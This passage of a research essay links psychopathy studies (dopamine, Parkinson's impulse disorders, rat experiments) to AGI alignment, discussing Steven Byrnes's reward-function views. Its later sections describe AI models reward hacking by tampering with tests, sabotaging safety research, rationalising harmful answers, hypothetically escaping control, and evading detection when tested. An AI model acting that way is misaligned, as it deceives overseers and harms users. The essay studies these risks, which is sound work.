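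Some of the disagreement may come from games in which one person's gain is another's loss. Talbot, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, avoided this by using the same kind of effort task that Lockwood used. On each trial, the 37 patients could rest for one credit or squeeze a handgrip for up to ten credits. The credits went to the patient on half the trials and to an anonymous stranger on the other half.

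The patients took the test once after their usual morning medication and once after skipping it. They worked harder for themselves than for the stranger, as healthy people do. But on medication, their willingness to work for the stranger increased relative to their willingness to work for themselves.

This is strong evidence against the idea that dopamine simply makes people selfish. It doesn't contradict the levodopa result on shocks, because here the patient had to make an effort to help the stranger but didn't have to give up a prize. The medication was also restoring dopamine the patients had lost, whereas the excess-drive account is about people whose response is too strong to begin with.

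### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behavior

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, which makes movement slow and difficult. Doctors treat it with levodopa or with dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients then develop an impulse-control disorder, such as pathological gambling, hypersexuality, compulsive shopping or binge eating. The drugs therefore provide a natural experiment in increasing the drive of middle-aged or elderly people with ordinary social motives.

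The best-known survey, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, covered 3,090 patients. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that 13.6% of them had an impulse-control disorder. Later surveys give similar figures when they use similar definitions:

- In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them.
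- In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports a rate of 12.7% among 613 patients and 1.6% among 179 people without the disease. Higher doses of agonists went with a higher risk.
- In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulsive behavior. This wider net took in harmless hobbies pursued to excess, and only 4.2% reported pathological gambling.

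If the two Luxembourg groups were otherwise alike, agonists caused a disorder in 8.5% of the patients who took them. The groups may have differed, because doctors choose who gets agonists and tend to give them to younger patients. But Carter and Hall note in *Parkinson's medication blamed for sexual offences* that the behavior usually starts after a patient begins treatment or takes a much larger dose, and usually stops when the dose falls. This timing makes it likely that the drugs are at least part of the cause.

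Doctors also prescribe dopamine agonists for restless legs syndrome (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*). Restless legs patients might provide a cleaner test of the drugs' effects because, unlike Parkinson's patients, they have not lost dopamine cells, but most of the research is on Parkinson's disease.

Even in Parkinson's patients, dopamine agonists may do more than make rewards more attractive. They mainly stimulate D2-type receptors, which in the go/no-go model reduces the influence of an action's drawbacks on the decision to take it. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* likewise attributes the impulse control disorders to both stronger sensitivity to reward and weaker control.

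### Whether the patients hurt other people

Nobody seems to have counted how many of these patients commit theft, fraud or assault. Carter and Hall describe criminal offenses as rare but give no rate. *Parkinson's Disease and the Law* (Amami, Ziemele and Albanese, 2020) collects court cases from Italy and the United Kingdom, but court cases can't provide a rate because they leave out patients who never went to court. Psychiatrists have described a woman who shoplifted many times while taking an agonist, but they found few other reports of impulsive stealing.

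Some of the known cases involve serious sexual offenses. Carter and Hall describe a former member of parliament in Tasmania who had sex with an underage girl while taking pramipexole. He had also visited prostitutes 506 times in two years. In a British case, police found almost 8,000 images of child sexual abuse on a patient's computer, all but one of which he had downloaded after starting treatment. Both men disowned what they had done and blamed the medication, though they had an obvious legal reason to do so. The courts treated both leniently.

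Another patient had less to gain from expressing regret. He developed sexual interests that distressed his wife, and said the drug had allowed him to act on desires that had previously embarrassed him. After a change of medication, he lost interest and regretted his behavior. This suggests a strong drive can suppress remorse while it lasts. Someone with such a drive all his life might never regret anything, which would help the excess-drive account explain why psychopathic people show so little guilt. But this is only one patient, and he may simply have changed his mind.

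Three patients at a hospital in Bern are an even worse fit for the picture of dopamine making people ruthless. Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues (2021), in *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, describe how they gave away money they couldn't afford to lose while taking agonists:

- A 49-year-old supported three asylum seekers, for whom he felt deep compassion. He gave them more than 15,000 Swiss francs and let one of them live in his house.
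- A taxi driver of 47 drove customers for free and lent them thousands of francs because he felt sorry for them and could not refuse. He also lost 27,000 francs on the stock market.
- A 56-year-old businessman gave his massage therapist an estimated 2.9 million francs over four years. She had told him that she would be ruined without his help.

The first two men's generosity faded after doctors reduced or replaced the agonist, but the businessman's generosity continued for five months after he stopped taking his. All three had also been in unusually high spirits, which can make people generous even without a dopamine drug.

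These men clearly still cared about other people, and the drug may even have made them care more. But the people closest to them suffered as a result. The businessman borrowed from friends, drew on his company's accounts and hid this from his wife out of embarrassment, until the authorities were about to evict them both. He is like the man who takes his friend's rent money and feels wretched about it, except that what he couldn't resist was a plea for help.

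The three cases show that a drug that causes gambling and hypersexuality in some patients can leave compassion intact, as the excess-drive account requires, though they can't show how common this is because the patients were chosen for their generosity. But a patient with a strong drive and intact compassion doesn't look much like a psychopath. He is ashamed, is often the main victim of his own behavior, and doesn't seem callous.

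If research confirms that patients with these disorders rarely hurt others on purpose, the full version of the excess-drive account would be hard to defend. In that version, a strong drive is enough to produce psychopathic behavior in someone who cares normally about others, and these patients are the closest thing to a test of that claim. The Vanderbilt group's two-part model would fit the finding better, because in that model the drive leads to harm mainly in people who are also less sensitive to others. The modest version of the excess-drive account would also remain defensible, provided that the drugs caused at least some extra harm.

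A defender of the full version could say that the test was unfair. Many patients have savings or can borrow, so they may seldom need to rob anyone to gamble, shop or pay for sex. They are also older than most offenders and often physically weak. Their habits and loyalties formed before the drug changed their drive, whereas someone with a strong drive since childhood might never have learned to restrain it. These objections are reasonable, but if the account depends on what happened in childhood, excess drive in an adult is no longer a sufficient explanation.

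Another reason to be careful with the laboratory studies is that impulse-control disorders usually take months to develop, as the dopamine system becomes more sensitive to the drug. A volunteer who makes choices an hour after one dose of levodopa hasn't gone through that change, let alone lived with a strong drive for decades.

### Cheating for money

In 2014, Nobuhito Abe and Joshua Greene linked the accumbens response to expected rewards with dishonesty in ordinary people. They scanned volunteers during a version of the monetary incentive delay task. In a separate task, the volunteers earned money by predicting coin flips. In some rounds they kept their predictions private and reported only afterwards whether they had been right, so they could lie.

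The experimenters couldn't tell whether any particular report was a lie, but they could detect repeated lying from a player's total. An honest player is right about half the time. Over 100 flips the standard deviation is 5, so a player who reports 70 correct predictions is four standard deviations above chance and has almost certainly cheated. Abe and Greene found that people cheated more if their nucleus accumbens responded more strongly while they waited for a reward.

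This result is correlational, but it supports the excess-drive account in one respect. The researchers measured the brain response in a task with no opportunity to cheat, so guilt or excitement about lying can't have caused it. However, the lies harmed only the people paying for the experiment, and only slightly, so someone who cheated in it may still be honest with friends.

Later work suggests that the accumbens matters more in some people than in others. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* describes a brain-scanning study in which accumbens activity was associated with cheating in people who cheated a lot, while activity in regions involved in self-control was associated with honesty. Abe (2020), in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, interprets related findings to mean that self-control helps habitual cheats to be honest and habitually honest people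 to cheat. If so, weak control doesn't always lead to bad behavior, and we can't predict what someone will do from a strong appetite or weak restraint unless we also know what he normally does.

Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, seem unusually honest. In *Do Patients With Parkinson’s Disease Exhibit Reduced Cheating Behavior?*, a similar prediction task identified about 3% of patients as dishonest, compared with 20% of healthy people. That fits the idea that dopamine makes dishonest gains tempting. But the researchers didn't compare patients on and off medication, and they acknowledged that levodopa could have produced the entire difference.

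### Rats that pay to avoid hurting a neighbor

In the rent-money formula, a bigger reward has the same effect as a bigger appetite for reward, so researchers can also test the idea by increasing the reward for doing harm. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, did this with rats. A rat could get a sugar pellet from either of two levers. Once it showed a preference for one, the researchers made that lever also shock a rat in the next compartment. They then watched for three days to see whether the first rat changed levers.

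| Situation | Rats tested | Rats that clearly switched |
|---|---|---|
| Equal food, preferred lever shocks a cage mate | 24 | 9 |
| Equal food, no shocks | 14 | 1 |
| Equal food, shocks unrelated to the lever | 8 | 0 |
| Equal food, preferred lever shocks an unfamiliar rat | 12 | 2 |
| Equal food, rat has never felt a shock itself | 14 | 2 |
| Shock lever pays two pellets, other lever pays one | 7 | 3 |
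| Shock lever pays three pellets, other lever pays one | 11 | 0 |

As a group, the rats avoided the harmful lever when it gave one extra pellet but not when it gave two. For the rats that switched levers, sparing a neighbor therefore seems to have been worth more than one extra pellet and, judging from the other group, less than two. The groups were small. Even if the size of the reward made no difference, all three switchers would have been in the group offered one extra pellet about 4% of the time.

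The experiment shows that an animal can dislike harming another and still do it when the reward is good enough. This is the central idea of the excess-drive account, but it is also true of any animal whose concern for others has a limit. The experiment doesn't show that some rats harm others because they want food unusually badly, since the researchers changed the reward and not the rats' dopamine.

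They also tested whether weaker concern for the other rat could lead to harm. In a separate group, they silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's distress. These rats switched levers less than untreated rats did, even though the harmful lever gave no extra reward. Weaker concern and a larger reward therefore led to the same behavior, as in the rent-money example.

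Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers, said in Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats* that his group doesn't know whether the rats' motive was selfish or altruistic. A rat might just find its neighbor's squeals unpleasant.

Another group, Hess and colleagues, later changed the experiment so that the harmless lever delivered no food, which meant that rats had to forgo food to spare their neighbors. *Exploring rodent prosociality* reports that female rats then gave their neighbors more shocks for food than males did, a difference that had not appeared in the original experiment.

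Practice also made rats less likely to spare another rat from shocks. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues gave 21 rats an average of 480 extra trials, until each had a firm preference for one lever, before adding the shocks. As a group, these rats didn't switch levers. Only their habit was stronger; their reward was no bigger and their cingulate cortex was undamaged. A man who has robbed people for twenty years may also continue partly from habit, whether he began because he wanted money too much or because he cared too little about his victims.

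## Missing or outweighed social motives in artificial general intelligence

In the lever experiments, researchers could make the food more tempting or, by silencing a brain region, make a rat less concerned about its neighbor. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have far more control, because they would write its reward function. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has spent years trying to work out what that function should be. He treats sociopaths as a warning about minds that lack social motives. If the excess-drive account is right, psychopathic people are also a warning that social motives can be present but outweighed by the drive for reward.

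### A learner whose rewards the programmers choose

Byrnes regards the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to do whatever has brought it reward. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he divides it into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with almost no knowledge. It gradually builds a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of different plans, and favors the plans with the highest predicted reward. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is wired by evolution and determines what counts as a reward.

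The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It adds that the theory would be of little use to AI safety if large language models, which learn mostly by predicting human text, turned out to be enough for AGI.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they wanted into its source code. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that this choice is by far the most important opportunity to make such a system safe. In an earlier talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he sorted the possible drives into three groups. The first contains drives, such as curiosity, that an AGI probably needs in order to become intelligent. The second contains other human drives, including social ones such as kindness, which an AGI could do without and so wouldn't have by default. The third contains anything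 else the programmers think of.

Byrnes considers two social drives the most important. Sympathy Reward (*Social drives 1*, 2025) makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that he is suffering. Approval Reward (*Social drives 2*, 2025) depends on how the friend feels about oneself. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but imagining someone's reaction can also trigger it faintly. Byrnes thinks this is where pride comes from. If a man considers robbing a friend who would then be evicted, Sympathy Reward makes him dislike the thought of the eviction, and Approval Reward makes him dislike being someone who robs his friends, even if this friend never finds out.

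An AGI with humanlike social drives would need concepts that correspond to human emotions, and its reward function would need a way to pick out those concepts from everything else the AGI had learned. The AGI would also have to use the concepts when it thought about people, and the resulting thoughts would have to trigger reward. Byrnes has suggestions for how to meet each requirement, but no working design.

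### Sociopaths as an existence proof

Byrnes prefers the word "sociopath" and applies it mainly to cold, unemotional people. He thinks many others diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder have something more like an anger problem.

In the talk, Byrnes used high-functioning sociopaths to argue that intelligence doesn't require social motives. Their brains learn in the same general way as anyone else's, and they can be highly competent, so the brain's learning methods must be able to work without built-in motivation toward compassion or friendship. He also said that an AGI without compassion would be "strictly easier" to build, because somebody has to add compassion and nobody knows how.

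Byrnes proposes a mechanism in a footnote to *Social drives 2*, but presents it only as a simple theory that he likes. Noticing another person normally causes a brief burst of physical arousal, and the strength of that burst multiplies the social rewards. Sociopaths have low arousal, so their sympathy and approval rewards are both weak. Arousal doesn't multiply most other drives, such as hunger, so those stay at normal strength. In the rent-money formula, this is a man with a low c and an ordinary a. The theory is therefore a version of the missing-caring account.

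Byrnes has also suggested that people with low arousal are easily bored and look for thrills to relieve the boredom. This would explain much of their impulsive behavior without an oversensitive reward system. This idea fits the weak skin conductance that Don Fowles tried to explain in 1980, but it doesn't predict the strong response to the prospect of money in the Vanderbilt study.

The theory also doesn't easily explain people who care a lot about approval and little about anyone's welfare. If low arousal weakens both of these social motives, one shouldn't so easily stay strong while the other is weak. Yet Lucy Foulkes and colleagues found that people with strong interpersonal psychopathic traits responded relatively fast for social rewards. One reader told Byrnes that she felt almost no concern for others but was extremely sensitive to their opinion of her. He answered that low arousal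 probably wasn't the explanation in her case, and that she might not notice her own feelings or might have learned to suppress them. He may well be right, but then low arousal is only one of several causes of low concern for others.

The excess-drive account weakens the existence proof most in its full version, in which psychopathic people care about others normally and so are not an example of a mind without social motives. In the dimensional version, excess drive explains only the impulsive-antisocial traits, so the cold, capable people Byrnes has in mind are still a fair example. The evidence on empathy favors the dimensional version here, since callous offenders responded weakly to other people's pain even when they had nothing to gain.

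But Byrnes himself said that high-functioning sociopaths have some social instincts, although these are very different from other people's. They therefore show only that a person can be intelligent with unusual or weak social motives. Machines are better examples of minds with no social motives at all. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to win because its programmers rewarded winning, and would have learned to lose if they had rewarded losing. AlphaZero can only play board games, though, so it doesn't prove that a general intelligence could lack social motives either.

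### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness by default

Byrnes's main argument doesn't rely on human sociopaths. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people. Random actions almost never create a company or a new science, so an AI that does these things must have a way to find the rare actions that work. Byrnes knows of only two ways that work in practice. An AI can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can want a particular outcome and search for actions that bring it about. He calls the second way consequentialism.

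An AI that searches for whatever works will lie and steal whenever that helps, unless its objective penalizes doing so. Writing such an objective is hard. An AI that earns reward for making people happy may find that forcibly drugging them is the surest method, and an AI that loses reward for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught. People also choose actions for their consequences, but Byrnes thinks evolution gave us social instincts that keep most of us from being ruthless.

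Byrnes accepts that language models are mostly not ruthless, because in his view they get nearly all their abilities by imitating people who aren't. But he argues that people invented science and industry with nobody to imitate, and that companies will want AI that can do the same. He predicts that either a new kind of AI will replace language models or developers will change language models until they depend on consequentialism, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases. In February 2026 he thought a replacement was more likely.

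A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, and that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it went beyond what people know. It might even learn to imitate the way people invent things, including their social instincts. In reply, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only reliable way is to select ideas by how well they help the models reach goals, and that centuries of such selection would dilute everything the models had learned from people. But this thought experiment is little evidence about the first few years in which such systems are dangerous, and human-like motives that fade over centuries might still last through those years.

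An AI can be ruthless and still care about people in some way. For example, an AI that drugs people to make them happy has a kind of social motive, but it is ruthless because nothing else restrains that motive.

### Dials and their settings

Byrnes has objected to describing psychopathic people in terms of deficits. Everyone's brain may have a setting for how much they enjoy scary movies, and someone who dislikes them has an unusual setting, not a broken part. The traits that make people callous could work the same way.

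If they do, a programmer who copied human social drives perfectly would still have to decide how strong to make them relative to curiosity, the AGI's assigned task, and each other. This is true whichever explanation of psychopathy is right, but the excess-drive account makes the problem more pressing because it implies that some people with ordinary levels of sympathy do serious harm. Byrnes plans to study how differences in the strength of innate drives produce different adult personalities, partly so that programmers can aim for the better ones.

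*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* uses an argument between an imaginary optimist and pessimist to examine how strong sympathy should be. An extremely weak Sympathy Reward does nothing, while an extremely strong one overrides every other motive, and the AGI might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips because that maximizes pleasure. The optimist infers that some strength in between must work. The pessimist replies that this argument isn't airtight and isn't much help if nobody knows the right strength. Byrnes leaves that question open.

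### When the stakes grow

In the rent-money example, an agent with all three weights at 1 turns down a prize of 10, because the harm to the friend counts for 8 and the expected punishment for 4. If the prize is 1,000 and nothing else changes, the total is 1,000 − 8 − 4 = +988, and the agent takes it. Its appetite for reward is still ordinary, and it cares about its friend as much as before. With these numbers, caring and fear together deter the agent only from taking prizes up to 12.

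Most people never face a temptation a hundred times larger than usual, but a very capable AGI might face such temptations constantly, because greater ability brings more ways to gain money, computing power and influence. In the scenario Byrnes considers, a superintelligence could take power from humanity if it wanted to.

The fear of punishment may disappear at the same time. The ordinary agent would take even a prize of 10 if it were certain to get away with it, because 10 − 8 = +2. Byrnes worries that much human decency depends on some small chance of getting caught, and that a superintelligence could make plans that left no such chance.

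He uses his own honesty as a test case. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. But he thinks pride in being honest motivates him more than fear of other people's reactions. Getting caught in a lie worries him even when the other person wouldn't much mind, while annoying people by disagreeing hardly bothers him if he is confident that he's right. He concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power but don't arise automatically. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, particularly when that person has never had so much power.

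Programmers could respond to large stakes by making the agent care more about others, by limiting the weight it can give a prize, or by forbidding certain acts outright. The table shows how each approach affects the decision about the rent money.

| Agent | Prize of 10 | Prize of 1,000 | Prize of 1,000, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2 | +988 | +992 |
| Caring weight raised to 130 | −1,034 | −44 | −40 |
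| No prize counts for more than 11 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| Firm rule against taking the money | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

### A larger caring weight

Programmers would have to raise c above 124.5 to make the agent refuse a prize of 1,000, and to about 125,000 to make it refuse a million. If the harm stays the same size, no fixed weight is enough for every prize. The problem is much milder when the harm grows with the prize. If the prize is 1,000 and the harm is 800, a weight of 1.25 is enough, because 1,000 − 1,000 − 4 = −4. The problem is hardest when an agent can gain enormously by hurting a few people.

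An agent with a very large c is also dangerous to the people it cares about. Suppose it could secretly drug an unhappy friend. This would do him 8 units of good but violate his wishes, which the agent counts as a harm of 20. It drugs him if 8c − 20 is positive, so programmers have to keep c below 2.5. They also need c above 0.75 to protect the rent money from an agent tempted by a prize of 10. Any value between these limits gives decent behavior in both situations. With a prize of 1,000, however, c would have to be both above 124.5 and below 2.5, which is impossible. The optimist's middle range can therefore vanish as the stakes grow, unless the agent's respect for people's wishes also gets stronger.

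*Social drives 1* gives more familiar examples of too much sympathy. A person may help someone at a third party's expense, or make someone feel better today in a way that leaves them worse off later. Sympathy also gives people some motive to override others' wishes to make them happier, as when doctors performed lobotomies on unhappy patients. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs this motive in people, but a programmer who strengthened only sympathy in an AGI would make that less likely.

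Because sympathy makes other people's suffering unpleasant, it also gives people a reason not to notice it. They can look away, or come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as not really a person, or as doing fine. Each of these reduces the harm the agent perceives without changing its caring weight, c. An agent with a c of 130 experiences a harm of 8 as 1,040 units of unpleasantness, so it has far more to gain than an ordinary agent from persuading itself that nobody is suffering.

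A large weight on social motives also does not help anyone the agent never regarded as a person. Byrnes worries that an AGI might care no more about people than most people care about bacteria, or might waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

### Rewards that level off

Human appetites often level off, since a second dinner is worth less than the first. Programmers could build a similar limit into an AGI. If no prize counts for more than 11, a prize of 1,000 or a million gives 11 − 8 − 4 = −1, and the agent does not take the money.

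The ceiling has to be low to work without a threat of punishment. When the agent can't be caught, the total is 11 − 8 = +3, and it steals. A ceiling below 8 would prevent this theft, but preventing a harm of 1 would take a ceiling below 1. An agent with a ceiling therefore won't do great harm for a great prize, but it may still do small harms for small prizes. Its concern for others must not level off in the same way, or the agent would treat a thousand victims much like a dozen.

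A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposed a more sophisticated version, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. It would give AIs constant absolute risk aversion, under which an amount of wealth x has the value

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

where α determines how quickly the value levels off. The value never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a guaranteed $500 is worth 0.993. A 99% chance of seizing unlimited wealth, with a 1% chance of getting nothing, is worth only 0.99. The AI would take the $500 even if it cared nothing for people.

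Byrnes replied that an AI so easily satisfied has little reason to be honest. Suppose a company asks it how to stop somebody else's dangerous AI and pays $500 for a plan that sounds good. The AI can collect the money for a bad plan before the disaster happens. If it cares enough about the disaster to give up the sure $500, it may prefer to escape and deal with the threat itself. In Byrnes's example, escape has a 50% chance of success, so honest advice is better only if it is more than 50% likely to work. The commenter objected that a risk-averse AI would prefer a nearly certain reduction in the danger to a gamble on eliminating it.

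They disagree partly about how hard it is to stop a rogue AI, which neither of them can know. Byrnes is right about the narrower point, because making an AI reluctant to gamble doesn't make it care whether its advice is true.

### Rules the agent won't break

An agent with a firm constraint excludes every option that involves taking the friend's money and then chooses the best of the rest, so the size of the prize can't change the result.

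*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* defends motives of this general type, which concern how an AI acts rather than only what it achieves. It argues that they don't have to resemble human virtues as long as they lead to safe behavior whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. But it concedes that this doesn't deal with the "nearest unblocked strategy", an option compatible with the AI's principles that still achieves its goals.

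A rule against one act does not weaken an agent's desire for the prize. An agent forbidden to take its friend's rent money might instead persuade him to lend it, knowing that he will be evicted. A larger prize also justifies a longer search for loopholes, since an agent that stands to gain 1,000 can spend 900 finding one and still be 100 better off.

Byrnes's pessimist argues that an AGI that wanted maximum pleasure for everyone, but also wanted to follow social norms, might gradually change the norms until people accepted the heroin drips. The optimist answers that an AGI that valued those norms would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes agrees with the optimist to the extent that he no longer thinks the problem is unsolvable in principle. However, the optimist's answer assumes that the AGI understands what a norm is for and wants to protect it. Such an AGI would already have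 something close to a social motive, and programmers would still have to make that motive strong enough.

### How far the human analogy goes

An AGI wouldn't have fixed human appetites, such as a craving for cocaine, or a nucleus accumbens that overreacts to the sight of cash. In people, excess drive is supposed to show up as impulsiveness, which is one reason people end up in prison. Byrnes thinks sociopaths are impulsive because of their low arousal, and that their impulsiveness holds no larger lesson about AI. An AGI with an overriding goal could be patient and careful, so impulsiveness would be the wrong sign of danger to look for.

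However, any goal without an upper limit could take the place of appetite. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AGI that only wanted to design better solar cells might pursue both as single-mindedly as a gambler pursues cash. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Even curiosity is risky, according to Byrnes, because an AGI might satisfy its curiosity instead of doing what people want.

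The difference between too much appetite and too little caring also matters less in a machine than in a person. As the rent-money example showed, too much appetite can lead to the same choices as caring and fear that are both too weak. In a person, the two have different causes and possible treatments, but for a programmer who can change any of the weights, they are the same problem described in two ways.

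If the caring weight c is small but positive, programmers can restore the balance by turning the other weights down, but if c is exactly zero, no change to the other weights will make the friend's eviction count.

An AGI might also learn a social motive and later lose it. In Byrnes's model, a learned desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. An AGI that learned to be kind because kindness earned praise could unlearn it after finding that flattery earned the same praise with less effort. Programmers might then mistake disappearing social motives for weak ones.

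### Why missing motives may still be the larger danger

Byrnes could fully accept the excess-drive account of people and still worry more about missing social motives in AGI than about outweighed ones. Evolution has given nearly everyone some concern for others, so it makes sense to ask what overrides it. Nobody has given an AGI any such concern, and programmers don't know how to install it, so they can't tune it.

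The formula supports him. With c = 0 and no punishment, an agent will ruin its friend for any prize, however small. Multiplying its caring weight by 130 still gives zero. Limiting the value of the prize to 11 doesn't help either, because the friend's loss subtracts nothing from it. Only punishment and firm rules are left to restrain the agent, and a very capable one may be able to evade both. By contrast, an agent whose caring is merely outweighed still leaves its friend alone when it has little to gain, as with the prize of 3 in the earlier example (3 − 8 = −5).

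Outweighed social motives may be harder to detect than missing ones, though. Experimenters already offer AI agents small temptations to see how they behave. An agent that cared about others an ordinary amount would pass these tests honestly, and its makers might then trust it with much more power. It could later meet a prize big enough to change its behavior. An agent that cared about nobody would fail the same tests unless it realized it was being watched. To find out whether a large prize would outweigh an agent's concern for others, testers would have to offer temptations as large as those it would meet in use, and they can't safely offer an AGI a real chance to seize power.

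## Artificial agents that pursue reward at others' expense

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so researchers studying whether artificial agents will misbehave for reward mostly have to use language models. Developers train these models to predict human text and then reward them for completing tasks. Some models learn to get the reward without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check their code. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a few cases, models have also harmed outsiders while pursuing a task.

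Neither behavior is necessarily approach dominance, since the agent may have no concern for others to begin with. The word "reward" can also mislead, because reward changes a model during training, but a model in use normally receives none, however well it does. Training reward is therefore more like an upbringing, which affects how much a man wants money and how much he cares about his friend, than like the money in the friend's drawer.

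### Cheating that spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing can lead it to do many others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models that had learned to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports a similar effect in models trained in coding environments that accidentally rewarded cheating. These models went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. After further training on human feedback, some of the misbehavior remained, but only in certain contexts.

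The idea that reward outweighs concern for others explains this poorly. If someone asks a model how to make money quickly and it recommends a crime, the model gains nothing from the answer, so R in the rent-money formula is zero. An agent that still cared about the victims would get a total of −cH, which is negative, and would give honest advice. So the model's concern must have changed, unless it had none to begin with. The insecure-code models received no reward even for their bad code, because they learned by copying examples.

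Some developers state in the training prompts that the bad behavior is acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented the wider misbehavior on standard tests, even though the model practiced the same acts. If the acts had simply strengthened a drive, this permission shouldn't have made much difference. The result makes more sense if the model learns what kind of character would act that way.

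Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested whether good behavior spreads too. At OpenAI, they replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations about health that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. It scored 40% for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks, while the other model scored 13.6%. The health conversations did not make passing a coding test less rewarding, so the improvement also looks like a change in general disposition.

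The new disposition may appear only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When someone complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, but none were when the person was on a road trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation. Harmful answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 22.3% when the researchers asked for an answer formatted like code. A fishing trip offers the model no more reward than a road trip, so the difference doesn't come from a larger reward overcoming the model's restraint. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the model has learned "conditional personas", characters that it adopts when the context resembles its training.

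However, reward hacking doesn't always lead to wider misbehavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments where it could cheat. Its cheating rate on one set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The most extreme kinds of wider misbehavior stayed near zero, though the model took harmful actions slightly more often in another test.

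### Rules that the model argues away

Khursheed and colleagues also came close to setting two rewards against each other. They trained copies of the model to follow a short list of rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded the copies for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 rounds of training, the original model gave harmful answers 82% of the time and the rule-trained copies 60%. By 120 rounds, the rates were about the same. When the researchers also rewarded rule-following on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. In the coding experiment, rewarding rule-following in separate conversations didn't reduce cheating.

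The model earned one reward for breaking rules in some situations and the other for following them elsewhere, so it could learn to do both. Because the two rewards never competed within the same choice, this result doesn't show a social motive losing to a stronger drive, although it resembles that. The initial resistance also wasn't specific to harm, since a copy of the model whose rules didn't mention harm resisted the training for about as long.

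In 92% of the rule-trained copies' harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". After the same training, only 34% of the original model's harmful answers included such an argument. The original model often treated the request as an ordinary math problem.

The rule-trained copies made the harm look smaller in their reasoning. If their concern had simply been outweighed, they might have admitted the harm and gone ahead anyway. If they had no concern, they might not have mentioned harm at all. In the formula, an agent with a prize of 10 and an ordinary caring weight refuses when it counts the harm as 12 (10 − 12 = −2) but accepts once it has persuaded itself that the harm is only 5 (10 − 5 = +5). A strong drive could produce this self-deception, but so could training that rewards any argument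 ending in compliance. The written reasoning also may not have caused the answer.

### Losing reward by chasing it

In some tests, language models have pursued one goal so persistently that they ended up worse off, whereas an agent with a dominant approach drive should be good at getting reward.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple games lasting 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. It could raise either quantity but had to wait for it to fall. Each unit added earned one point, but when a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. The model saw the points for each quantity separately at every step.

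Both models managed a single quantity well. With two, they often began sensibly but then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units at step 99 to a quantity that was already more than 10,000 too high. This earned it 325 points but lost it more than 100,000.

An appetite for points doesn't explain that choice. It more closely resembles the tendency to keep pressing a button regardless of the outcome, which Pauli and colleagues measured in young people with conduct disorder. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to copy its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. They also suggest that training may have taught models to add up rewards linearly. Under that rule, putting everything into one goal is often advantageous.

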